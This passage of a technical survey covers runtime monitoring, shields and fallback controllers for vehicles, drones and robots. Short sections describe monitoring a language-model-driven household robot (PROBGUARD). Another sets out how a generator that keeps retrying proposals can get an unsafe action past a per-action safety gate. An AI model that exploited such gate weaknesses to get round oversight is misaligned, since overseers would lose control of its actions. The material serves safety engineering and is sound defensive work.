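Monitors that estimate probabilities have the same problem. If there is a 0.1% chance of a violation in each step, the chance of at least one is about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps. With a long enough horizon, the estimate exceeds any fixed alarm threshold even though the risk per step is the same.

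If a violation is already certain, the monitor can look far ahead without acting early. *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, by Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues, describes monitors that report how many steps remain before the nearest violation. A vehicle whose camera will fail in a minute could then keep driving while it looks for a safe place to stop, and brake on the spot only if it hasn't found one when 4.6 s remain.

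### Computing every state the system could reach

A monitor can also predict violations by computing which states the machine could reach within the next N steps, as some Simplex switches do. It raises an alarm if any of those states is unsafe. As long as its model includes everything that can happen, the monitor can't miss a violation within those N steps.

However, the set of reachable states grows quickly. If another vehicle's speed is known exactly but its acceleration only to within 1 m/s², the monitor can predict that vehicle's position to within 0.5 m after 1 s, 3.4 m after 2.6 s and 12.5 m after 5 s.

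In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement*, Yoon, Chou and colleagues wanted to predict when a drone would leave a *geofence*, the region where it is allowed to fly. Computing all its reachable states in real time was too difficult because of the wind and because the autopilot may be proprietary. Their monitor instead checks, without needing a model of the autopilot, whether any sequence of commands would have the drone inside the fence at a given future time with probability at least θ, which they set close to 1.

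The monitor predicts the drone's motion with simple equations, a correction learned from recent prediction errors, and random noise for the wind. It then finds a margin that contains the noise with probability θ. Suppose a drone is flying straight at the fence at 15 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². In the next 4 s, it would cover 60 m at constant speed or 44 m with full braking. If the margin for the noise is 5 m, the monitor raises an alarm when the fence is less than 49 m away.

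Yoon and colleagues tested this on data from one flight in windy conditions. They fitted the model to 800 s of the flight, then tested it on later parts using 250 random fences and horizons of up to 12 s. The monitor missed fewer than 1% of violations, and its false positive rate was below 0.3%. These are good results, but the training and test data came from the same aircraft on the same day.

The alarm means that even the best sequence of commands may no longer keep the drone inside the fence with the required probability. An air traffic manager can use it to prepare for the drone's arrival, but a fallback should have taken over earlier, as with a conclusive verdict on the safety requirement. To give the fallback enough time, the monitor would have to check the fallback's path, starting after the response latency. The drone can also leave the fence without an alarm, because the autopilot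 may not use the commands that would have kept it inside.

### Extrapolating recent motion

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, do without a model of the machine or its controller. Their monitor fits a polynomial to the last few states and extends it into the future. With three positions x₀, x₋₁ and x₋₂, taken τ seconds apart with the latest first, it estimates

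speed v = (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ

acceleration a = (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂)/τ²

position after T seconds = x₀ + vT + aT²/2

The usual measure in driving, *time to collision*, divides the gap by the closing speed and ignores acceleration. Suppose the vehicle follows a lorry at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and the lorry starts to brake at 5 m/s². One second later, the gap is 27.5 m and is closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 5.5 s. If the vehicle holds its speed and the lorry keeps braking, they collide 2.5 s from that moment, which is the time the formula with acceleration gives.

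Henzinger and colleagues prove that the error of a polynomial of degree l is on the order of T^(l+1) + τ. With degree 2, doubling the horizon T makes the first term eight times larger. The proof assumes the motion is smooth, with known limits on how quickly it changes, so a sudden swerve can push the error past the bound.

They compared the two methods in simulations of a small racing car that had to stay at least 0.5 m from the edge of the track. One type of controller followed a planned path, and the other steered towards the largest gap, which made the car move less smoothly. The percentages in the table are shares of all simulation steps.

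| Controller and horizon | Missed, polynomial | Missed, time to collision | False warnings, polynomial | False warnings, time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 0.01% | 0.42% | 1.25% | 3.81% |
| Planned path, 1 s | 0.08% | 1.21% | 9.02% | 21.39% |
| Largest gap, 0.5 s | 0.09% | 2.45% | 4.69% | 1.60% |
| Largest gap, 1 s | 0.04% | 1.14% | 22.88% | 17.24% |

The polynomial missed far fewer violations in every case, but it gave more false warnings for the less smooth controller. Doubling the horizon from 0.5 s to 1 s made false warnings much more common. With the polynomial and the largest-gap controller, they rose from 27% to 64% of all warnings. In a simulated F-16 that had to stay within a range of altitudes, neither method missed a violation, but the polynomial gave far fewer false warnings.

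The error bound doesn't account for measurement errors, which could be a serious problem on a real vehicle. If positions arrive every 0.1 s and each can be wrong by 5 cm, the estimated speed can be wrong by 1 m/s and the estimated acceleration by 20 m/s². Over 2 s, the speed error shifts the predicted position by 2 m and the acceleration error by 40 m. A designer would have to smooth the data first, which adds delay.

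### Attaching a probability to a prediction

Some predictors, such as neural networks, have no useful error bound. A designer can instead measure the predictor's errors on earlier runs and use *conformal prediction* to turn them into a guarantee.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann et al., 2022) applies this to signal temporal logic, which expresses requirements on measured quantities, such as "the vehicle always stays more than 2 m from any object". The logic also gives each run a *robustness*, the margin by which it meets or breaks the requirement. In this example, the robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus 2 m, so a negative value means a violation.

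The designer collects K calibration runs and calculates for each

R = predicted robustness − true robustness

Let C be the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of these errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new run,

P(true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. Suppose this is 3 m. If the monitor predicts a robustness of 4 m for a new run, the bound puts the true value at 1 m or more. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the prediction falls below 3 m. (Fallback-Safe MPC, a control method in the next section, also uses conformal prediction to calibrate its alarm.)

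The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a poor one makes C larger and causes more false alarms. A longer horizon usually has the same effect, because prediction errors grow.

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of these runs is equally likely. The runs are exchangeable if they all come independently from the same distribution, but not if the designer calibrates on dry roads and the vehicle then drives on ice.

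Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all runs, including the uneventful ones. If a pallet appears in one run out of 1,000, the bound could fail in every run with a pallet and still hold in 99.9% of runs. To limit the share of violations that the monitor misses, the designer has to calibrate on runs with violations. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 such runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list of errors. The guarantee also covers only one prediction per run, so a monitor that makes ten per second needs a larger margin if all of them have to be right.

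### A model learned from behaviour

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents and self-driving software that learns its model from recorded runs. The monitor reduces each state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, then counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next step 31 of those times, so the model gives this transition a probability of about 17%.

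The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The monitor uses it to calculate the probability that the system never reaches an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

In a driving simulator, the monitor warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios, which included collisions and breaches of traffic law. The table shows the range of average warning times across these scenarios and the false-alarm rate in separate tests without violations.

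| Threshold θ | Warning time | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 s, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the only setting without false alarms, the average warning was shorter than 1 s in three of the seven scenarios. In one of these, which ended in a collision, it was 0.34 s, while the example vehicle needs 2.6 s at 20 m/s. Each check takes about 0.1 s, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest running one every 0.5 to 1 s, so a warning of 0.34 s could be over before the next check. They measure the warning time up to the violation, so a detection rate of 100% doesn't mean a fallback would have worked every time.

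They also tested the monitor on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the robot or added a warning to the model's prompt.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
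| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe outcomes, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. Warning the model instead cut unsafe outcomes by about two thirds and preserved most of the model's usefulness. However, warnings aren't a verified fallback, because they work only if the model changes its plan.

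Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculated that a formal guarantee on the estimated probability would take between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests. Such a guarantee covers errors from too little data, but not from leaving out a relevant fact. If the risk of a fire depends on how long the stove has been on, and the model doesn't record this, more runs won't correct the estimate.

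### Violations with and without warning signs

Gradual degradation is the easiest kind of violation to predict. Suppose the proof assumes that the vehicle can stop from 20 m/s within 40 m, and brake wear increases its actual stopping distance by 10 cm every week. If the stopping distance is now 39 m, the assumption will fail in about ten weeks, and the owner has plenty of time to replace the pads. The prediction needs a model of brake wear, which the original proof didn't include, but that model is simple and easy to check against measurements.

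Other violations have a precursor that a wider model can include. In the Culver City crash, the vehicle ahead changed lanes about three seconds before the Tesla's system detected the fire truck. With a model in which drivers swerve around obstacles, a monitor could have treated that lane change as a warning. But most lane changes have nothing to do with obstacles. If one in 1,000 is made to avoid an obstacle, a monitor that responds to every lane change raises 999 false alarms for every correct one. Full braking would be unacceptable at that rate, but the car could wait a few seconds before accelerating.

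Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for some change in conditions after calibration. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) enlarges the margin C to cover any new distribution within a chosen distance ε of the calibration distribution. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) derives a lower bound on robustness that holds with high probability under such a shift.

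Here ε is the largest amount by which the shift can change the probability of any event. If ε is 2 percentage points, a margin that is large enough for 97% of runs before the shift is still large enough for at least 95% afterwards. But if the designer allows errors in 5% of runs and ε is 5 points or more, this method can't give a finite margin. The limit ε is also a new assumption, which the designer has to justify and may have to monitor.

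This protection can also fail to cover the runs that matter. Suppose no calibration run contained a pallet, but 1% of real runs do, and nothing else has changed. The shift is only 1 percentage point, so a robust guarantee of 95% still holds. But it would hold even if the monitor were wrong in every run with a pallet, because those are only 1% of all runs.

Some violations have no precursor, such as a pallet falling from a bridge just in front of the vehicle. Adding this event to the model doesn't make it predictable. If the model allows a pallet to fall at any moment, a logical monitor reports "not yet known" until one does, and a monitor that computes reachable states raises an alarm at every bridge. The designer can still make the vehicle slow down before bridges so it has room to stop if something falls.

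## Restricting actions so that a fallback always remains available

A vehicle can keep enough room to stop throughout the drive, instead of slowing down only before bridges. More generally, a designer can forbid any action that could leave a machine without a working fallback.

For the pallet, the restriction is a speed limit. The vehicle's controller must never exceed the 19.56 m/s calculated earlier, even on an empty road. On a bend where only 20 m of road is visible ahead, the limit drops to 11.5 m/s. The monitor's alarm now always comes in time for a stationary object that first appears at the farthest visible point, even though the monitor is no faster than before.

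### Deriving a shield from a safety game

For machines with many possible actions, an algorithm can work out which ones to forbid. The designer describes the machine and its surroundings as a *safety game*. In each round, the machine takes an action and the environment makes any move that the model allows. The machine wins if it stays in safe states forever. The algorithm starts with the set of all safe states and repeats one step:

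- Remove every state in which no action keeps the machine inside the remaining set for every possible move of the environment.

The procedure stops when no more states need to be removed. The remaining states form the *winning region*. In each of them, the machine has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the environment does. A *shield* is a component that permits only such actions.

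Suppose a robot walks along a row of cells numbered upward from 0, and cell 0 is a drop. In each round the robot chooses +1, 0 or −1, and the wind then subtracts 0 or 1 from its position. From cell 1, the action +1 takes the robot to cell 2, and the wind leaves it in cell 2 or 1. Both are safe, and the same action works in every higher cell, so the algorithm removes nothing. The shield permits these actions:

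| Cell | Permitted actions | Why it forbids the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | after 0, the wind could push the robot into cell 0, and −1 leads straight there |
| 2 | +1, 0 | after −1, the wind could push the robot from cell 1 into cell 0 |
| 3 | +1, 0, −1 | |

The repetition matters when danger builds up over several rounds. Suppose that in the model the wind can subtract up to 2, but the robot can hold on to a rail in cell 5 and stay there. The algorithm removes cell 1 first, because even +1 could end in cell 0. It then removes cell 2, because +1 from there could end in cell 1, which has been removed. Cells 3 and 4 follow for the same reason. Cell 5 stays in the set because of the rail. Cell 6 stays because +1 ends in cell 5 at worst, but the shield blocks standing still there, since that could take the robot to cell 4, where a series of strong gusts would carry it over the edge a few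 rounds later.

The winning region is the viability kernel of the model, calculated for the worst environment behaviour the model allows. Solving the game also produces a strategy for staying in the region, which can serve as the fallback. In a Simplex design, the recoverable region instead depends on a fallback chosen beforehand.

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed shields for digital circuits that are too complex to verify. One example is a traffic light controller that must never show green to both roads. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary. It intervenes when the controller is about to leave the winning region, the set of states from which safety can still be guaranteed, because once the circuit enters an unsafe state, it is too late to correct the output that led there. In one small example,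 the next input alone determines whether the circuit becomes unsafe. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it must act one step earlier.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the method to programs that learn by trial and error. The shield can either give the program a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the program chooses it. They proved that the shield forbids an action only if, in the model, the environment could then force a violation whatever the program does.

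In one example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The level could rise by 6 litres before the valve can close, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. This rule comes from solving a game with 602 states, so nobody had to write it by hand.

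### When the wind is stronger than the model allows

The first model assumes that the wind subtracts at most 1. If a real gust subtracts 2 when the robot is in cell 1, the shield permits only +1, which takes the robot to cell 2, and the gust then blows it into cell 0, where it falls. The fall is the first observation that refutes the assumption about the wind. If the robot starts in cell 2 instead, the same action and gust leave it in cell 1, so a monitor can at least report the violation while the robot is still standing.

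A robot that always chooses +1 loses one cell with each gust of 2 and none with an ordinary wind of 1. If the wind never drops to 0, a robot that starts in cell k falls at the k-th gust. To be sure of surviving k gusts, it has to start in cell k + 1 or higher.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues gives no protection once observations contradict its model. The shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model, so their game counts a contradiction as a win for the machine. They merge all these cases into one state from which the machine can no longer lose, so the shield permits every action from then on. The designer needs another component to take over at that point.

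*Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) studies controllers that keep working after a limited number of violations. A *k-resilient* controller keeps its guarantees if at most k violations occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover (*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, 2014). The method builds this tolerance into the controller's normal behaviour instead of adding a recovery routine afterwards.

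In the wind example, let j be the number of strong gusts the robot must still be able to survive. The shield permits an action only if the cell number plus the action is at least j + 2.

| Cell | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | none | none |
| 2 | +1, 0 | +1 | none |
| 3 | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0 | +1 |
| 4 | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0 |

Each gust the robot must be able to survive moves the whole pattern up by one cell. After a gust, j falls by one and the shield uses the next column to the left.

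The robot must climb to regain its tolerance, and it gains a cell only when the wind is 0. The original assumption allows a wind of 1 in every round, so even a very long period without violations may not help the robot recover. A claim of k-resilience would therefore need a further assumption that calm rounds occur. *DCSYNTH* (2017), a tool for constructing such controllers, supports a variant that limits how often violations occur, but this has the same problem. If a strong gust comes only once every 100 rounds and the wind otherwise stays at 1, the robot still loses a cell every 100 rounds and eventually falls.

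A controller can sometimes tolerate more violations of its assumptions than a designer would expect. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) examines a delivery robot that has to avoid an obstacle, assuming that the robot always moves as commanded. An automated analysis showed that a controller could tolerate five violations of the assumptions.

*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) gives an algorithm for finding strategies that tolerate as many disturbances as possible. It extends earlier work on safety games to many other kinds of game, and the strategies are typically no larger than ordinary winning ones. In the wind example, the most tolerant strategy is to choose +1 forever, which is of little use if the robot has work to do in cell 3.

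### Shields for late observations

So far, the shield has always had the robot's current position. Suppose the position reading arrives one round late. If the reading is "cell 2" and the robot has chosen 0 since then, it could be in cell 2 or cell 1. The shield can permit only actions that are safe in both cells, which leaves +1. With an up-to-date reading of cell 2, the robot could also have chosen 0.

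A delay can even make a safe system impossible to control. Suppose cell 3 is also a drop, so only cells 1 and 2 are safe. With up-to-date readings, the shield permits only +1 in cell 1 and only 0 (standing still) in cell 2, and the robot can stay safe forever by following these rules. Both actions leave it in cell 1 or 2, depending on the wind. If the reading is a round late, the shield can't determine which cell the robot is in, and no action is safe in both. Moving +1 could send the robot from cell 2 into cell 3, and standing still could send it from cell 1 into cell 0.

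*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) includes the delay in the safety game. The resulting shields guarantee safety as long as the model is correct and no observation is later than the assumed worst case. The paper also introduces two strategies for reducing how often the shield intervenes.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which presents the same approach, describes tests in the driving simulator Carla, where the shields had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and between cars at intersections. The paper also defines a state's *robustness*, which measures how close it is to an unsafe state, and its *controllability*, which is the longest delay under which it still counts as safe. In the row with two drops, both safe cells have a controllability of zero. When several safe actions are available, a shield could use these scores to choose one that leaves more room for later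 mistakes.

The tests show that the method can handle realistic driving scenarios, but only in simulation. The limit on the delay is also an assumption and needs its own monitor.

### Checking a backup plan before each step

Solving a safety game requires a finite model that is small enough to search. A designer can avoid this by checking individual plans while the machine runs. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a design that repeats these steps:

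1. The unverified controller proposes a sequence of commands.
2. A checking program simulates them. They must not break the safety requirement, and they must end in a region where a verified backup controller can keep the machine safe for good.
3. If the check succeeds, the machine carries out the first command and stores the rest.
4. If it fails, the machine carries out the commands it stored in the previous cycle, then hands control to the backup controller permanently.

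The stored commands always lead from the machine's current state to the backup controller's region, so the machine can return there even if the next check fails.

Storing a checked plan lets the machine go to places where the backup controller wouldn't work on its own. Suppose a vehicle must never stop on a railway crossing. If it brakes while crossing slowly, it may stop on the tracks. But it can safely enter the crossing if it has stored a checked plan for driving across and stopping on the other side. If the main controller then outputs an unsafe action halfway across, the vehicle completes the stored plan.

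In Mehmood and colleagues' black-box Simplex architecture, even the controller that proposes the backup plans can be unverified. The machine uses a plan only after the plan has passed a check, and if a new plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. The safety proof depends on the checking program and its model of the machine. A poor backup controller makes the machine fall back more often but doesn't make it unsafe.

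As with other checks made during operation, the price is more computation in every cycle.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

A stored plan is useful only if the machine can carry it out with the information it still has. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, consider drones and aircraft that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. The network may fail on unfamiliar images, for example in rain if it was trained only on images of clear weather. Their method is a form of *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command, then plans again.

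Let x be the true state and x̂ the estimate from the camera. The designer chooses a tolerance for the error x − x̂, and an error outside this tolerance is a *perception fault*. After a fault, the fallback uses only measurements y that remain accurate, such as the aircraft's speed.

The fallback has to reach a *recovery set* X_R. This is a set of safe states in which a simple recovery policy π can keep the machine, using only y:

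f(x, π(y), w) ∈ X_R, for every x in X_R and every disturbance w

Here f gives the next state. For a drone, the recovery set might be the states in which it has landed somewhere safe, because it can stay on the ground without a position estimate.

At each step t, the program makes an ordinary plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only y. It must satisfy the safety requirement for all disturbances and all errors within the tolerance, and end in the recovery set. Both plans must begin with the same command.

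If a fault occurs at step t + 1, the program can't make a new plan because its estimate is now unreliable, but it still has the fallback plan from step t. The command the machine just carried out was also the first command of that plan, so the machine can continue with the second. If the two plans had begun differently, the machine might now be somewhere the fallback plan doesn't cover.

The monitor must therefore raise the alarm no later than the first step at which the error exceeds the tolerance. If it is one step late, the program has already made a new plan from a bad estimate, and the proof no longer applies.

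### The probability that the alarm comes in time

The monitor can't measure the perception error directly, so it uses an anomaly score, which is higher for less familiar images. To calibrate it, the designer records runs in which the true state is known and notes the score at the first fault of each run. Let A be this set of scores. Ignoring ties, the monitor raises an alarm at score a if

(number of scores in A above a + 1) / (|A| + 1) ≤ 1 − δ

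Suppose A contains 99 scores and δ is 5%. The monitor raises an alarm when the current score is higher than at least five of them. If a new fault comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of being too low to trigger the alarm.

Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction, as in the previous section, but calibrate it only on runs with faults. They use only the first fault of each run, so a single guarantee covers the whole run even though the monitor checks the score at every step.

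Together with the fallback plans, this gives

P(no violation during the run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV(P, P′)

- δ is the share of faults that the designer allows the monitor to miss.
- 1/(|A| + 1) allows for the limited number of recorded faults. With 99 of them, it is 1%.
- TV(P, P′) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to the same event. P is the distribution of the state, estimate and score at the first fault during calibration, and P′ is the corresponding distribution in operation.

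With 99 recorded faults, a δ of 4% and a distance of zero between the distributions, the machine satisfies the safety requirement in at least 95% of runs. If the distance is 10 percentage points, the guarantee drops to 85%. The designer can't bound this distance without further assumptions. It is zero if the environments come from the same distribution as before and the calibration runs used the same controller, with a supervisor that knew the true state and triggered the fallback at each fault. The guarantee also assumes that the remaining measurements are accurate and the disturbances stay within their limits.

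### A drone over a road and an aircraft on a runway

Sinha and colleagues tested the planning method, Fallback-Safe MPC, on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor, so the tests did not measure detection. In one test, the drone's vision failed while it was landing. With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone flew up and away into open space, but it crashed with a controller that assumed its vision would never fail.

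In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. Its recovery set was the ground on either side. The drone slowed as it approached and crossed only after the program had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault, the drone had to crash-land on the road because by then no plan could reach safe ground from its position.

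The whole method, including the alarm, was tested on an aircraft taxiing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the runway's centre line. Its neural network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included snow, rain and darkness. The tolerance was 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

The designers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed faults stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting, and the alarm almost never went off falsely, even with a bound as low as 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would have left the runway if it had not stopped.

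The remaining stops, fewer than one in five, were unnecessary for safety. The monitor detects perception faults, which don't always lead to accidents. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so each unnecessary stop ends the run.

### When the observations don't settle what is safe

The robot with late readings and the aircraft with an imprecise camera both have to act without knowing their exact state. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) study the general problem in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. A *generator*, such as a language model that plans a robot's actions, proposes actions to a gate. The gate admits only actions that are safe in every state the observations haven't ruled out. If no action is safe in all of those states, the gate hands control to the fallback.

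They prove that

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ ε_t + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside C. ε_t is the probability that the gate is wrong at step t about which actions are safe throughout C, and it is zero if the gate uses an exact, deterministic check. η is the remaining risk in the safety proof for the fallback and the model. The generator doesn't appear in the bound, so a company could replace its language model without redoing the proof, as long as the new one can't bypass the gate.

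The bound doesn't hold for a gate that only tests each proposed action separately. Suppose the gate admits 5% of unsafe actions and the generator keeps proposing new actions until the gate admits one. If the errors are independent and all the proposals are unsafe, the gate has a 40% chance of admitting one within 10 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. Many planners try again after a rejection, so this can happen even if the generator isn't malicious. To prevent it, the gate has to limit the probability that *any* action in its permitted set is unsafe.

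Better software can't remove all the uncertainty, however. Suppose an action is safe in state x but not in state x′. Let α be the probability that the gate permits something unsafe in x′, and β the probability that it refuses the safe action in x. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + TV ≥ 1

Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the gate's observations in the two states. If it is 0.3 and the designer wants α to be at most 1%, β must be at least 69%, so the gate refuses the action at least 69% of the time when the action is safe. In the row with two drops, late readings can make cells 1 and 2 look identical, so the distance is zero. A gate that permits +1 nine times out of ten in cell 1 then permits it just as often in cell 2.

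The machine can still operate safely if it uses an action that is safe in both states, or if the designer prevents it from reaching the dangerous one. The paper is a draft without experiments, but the proof of this inequality takes only a few lines and doesn't depend on a particular kind of sensor.

### What the restrictions cost

In good visibility, the restriction means the vehicle drives at 19.56 m/s instead of 20 m/s, so a journey takes about 2% longer. In fog that limits its view to 20 m, it has to drive at 11.5 m/s, and the journey takes about 75% longer.

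Poorly chosen restrictions can rule out much more than safety requires. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cruise control that must keep a car more than 10 m behind the one in front. A program can delay or block the controller's commands and insert its own. It blocks an acceleration when the gap is 79 m because the designer's rules allow acceleration only when the gap is more than 100 m. The car is closing at about 5.5 m/s, and braking at the model's maximum of 3 m/s² would match the other car's speed after using up only about 5 m of the gap. A shield derived from a safety game would permit the acceleration.

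A designer can also restrict actions less by accepting some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the lowest achievable probability of an accident, such as slipping into lava in a simple computer game. The user sets a threshold for how much risk the shield allows.

Such a threshold can be misleading if it applies to each action separately. Suppose the wind in the first example subtracts 0 in 50% of rounds, 1 in 49% and 2 in 1%. A robot that always chooses +1 has a 2% chance of ever falling if it starts in cell 1, and 0.04% if it starts in cell 2. With a threshold of 0.1%, the shield lets the robot stand still in cell 3, because the risk is only 0.04% if it chooses +1 from then on. But if it stands still every time it returns to cell 3, it repeats that risk and falls about once every 5,000 rounds.

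In cell 1, no action meets this threshold. The same is true in any state outside the winning region. A machine can be in such a state because it started there or because the environment violated the model, so the designer has to specify in advance what the machine does in these states. Freezing can be riskier than moving. For the robot in cell 1, freezing means choosing 0, and then an ordinary wind of 1 is enough to blow it over the edge. Choosing +1 doesn't meet the threshold either, but only a gust of 2 would make the robot fall.

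## When the fallback depends on the violated assumption

The vehicle's limit of 19.56 m/s is safe only on a road where it can brake at 5 m/s², because the recoverable region comes from a model that contains this figure. If the road allows only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows to 66.7 m, and with the 0.6 s latency the vehicle stops for a pallet first seen at 50 m only as long as

0.6v + v²/6 ≤ 50

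so the highest safe speed falls to about 15.6 m/s. A vehicle that keeps to the old limit detects the pallet at 50 m, brakes 0.6 s later as planned, and still hits it at 12.4 m/s.

An alarm can mean that the model is wrong, but the fallback it triggers may be safe only according to that same model. This circularity doesn't arise with every assumption. For example, a pallet in the lane violates the assumption that no stationary object stands there, but the proof that braking works doesn't depend on that assumption. A designer therefore has to record which proofs use each assumption.

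| Proof that uses the assumption | Example | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation only | "No stationary object stands in the lane" | the fallback still works |
| Normal operation and fallback | "The vehicle can brake at 5 m/s²" | the fallback may not work when the alarm comes |
| Fallback only | "The standby battery can power the brakes" | nothing, until the vehicle needs the fallback |

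Detecting the failure before any pallet appears may not be enough. Suppose a sensor reports that the road has just become wet while the vehicle is driving at 19.56 m/s, and the vehicle brakes at once. It needs 75.5 m to stop but can see only 50 m, so it will hit a pallet 51 m ahead. The recoverable region shrinks as soon as the road changes, so the vehicle can end up outside it without anyone having made a mistake.

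### What ModelPlex checks, and when

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method, first published in 2014, for deriving monitors from a safety proof. Its running example is a water tank that must not overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level x and sets a flow f. The flow must lie between −1, which drains the tank as fast as possible, and (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. At the upper limit, the tank is exactly full after ε seconds, the longest possible wait before the controller runs again. In the model, the level changes at the rate f and nothing else affects it.

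Suppose m is 1, ε is 2 s and the level is 0.6, so the highest flow the model allows is 0.2. ModelPlex provides three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | after the controller chooses a command, before the valves move | whether the model allows this command | it rejects a flow of 0.3 |
| Prediction monitor | at the same moment | whether the command stays safe if the physics deviate from the model by up to δ | with δ = 0.05, it rejects any flow above 0.15 |
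| Model monitor | at the start of the next cycle | whether the model can explain the change since the last measurement | after 2 s at a flow of 0.15, it raises an alarm unless the level is 0.9 |

If any monitor raises an alarm, the fallback takes over. The model monitor would also raise an alarm at a level of 0.85, where the tank is in no danger, because the proof no longer describes this tank. Real measurements are never exact, so a practical model includes the expected sensor error, and only larger deviations cause an alarm.

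The monitors come from the logic of the proof. Where the safety theorem has [α], for every run of the model α, the model monitor uses ⟨α⟩, which means "after at least one run". If x is the old state and x⁺ the new one, the monitor has to check

⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)

or in words, whether some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. A theorem prover converts this into plain arithmetic before the system starts operating. For the tank, the result is

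- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where t⁺ is the time since the last measurement. During operation, the monitor only has to insert numbers. Mitsch and Platzer prove that as long as every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the safety requirement holds at each of them.

They also simulated a tank with a controller monitor and a model monitor but no prediction monitor. At 4 s the controller chose an unsafe inflow, which the controller monitor rejected before it reached the valves. From 12 to 14 s an unexpected inflow of 0.05 entered the tank. The model monitor detected this inflow at 14 s, after it had ended, and the fallback prevented an overflow because the disturbance was small. The disturbance had raised the level by 0.1, so the tank would have overflowed before the alarm if the controller had been filling it to more than 0.9.

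ModelPlex takes its fallback from the verified controller in the model. For the tank, the fallback is to open the outlet. If the level is too high because the outlet is blocked, the model monitor detects the problem but triggers a response that can't solve it.

### Two theorems about recovery

In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about what a fallback can achieve after an alarm. Both theorems use an *invariant* J, a condition that implies the safety requirement and that every round of the model preserves. A fallback is any program whose commands the controller model allows.

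The controller may choose a command that the model doesn't allow while the system is in a state that satisfies J. If the fallback replaces that command with an allowed one before it has any physical effect, every state that the modelled physics can then lead to also satisfies J. This is because an allowed command followed by the modelled physics is an ordinary round of the model, and ordinary rounds preserve J.

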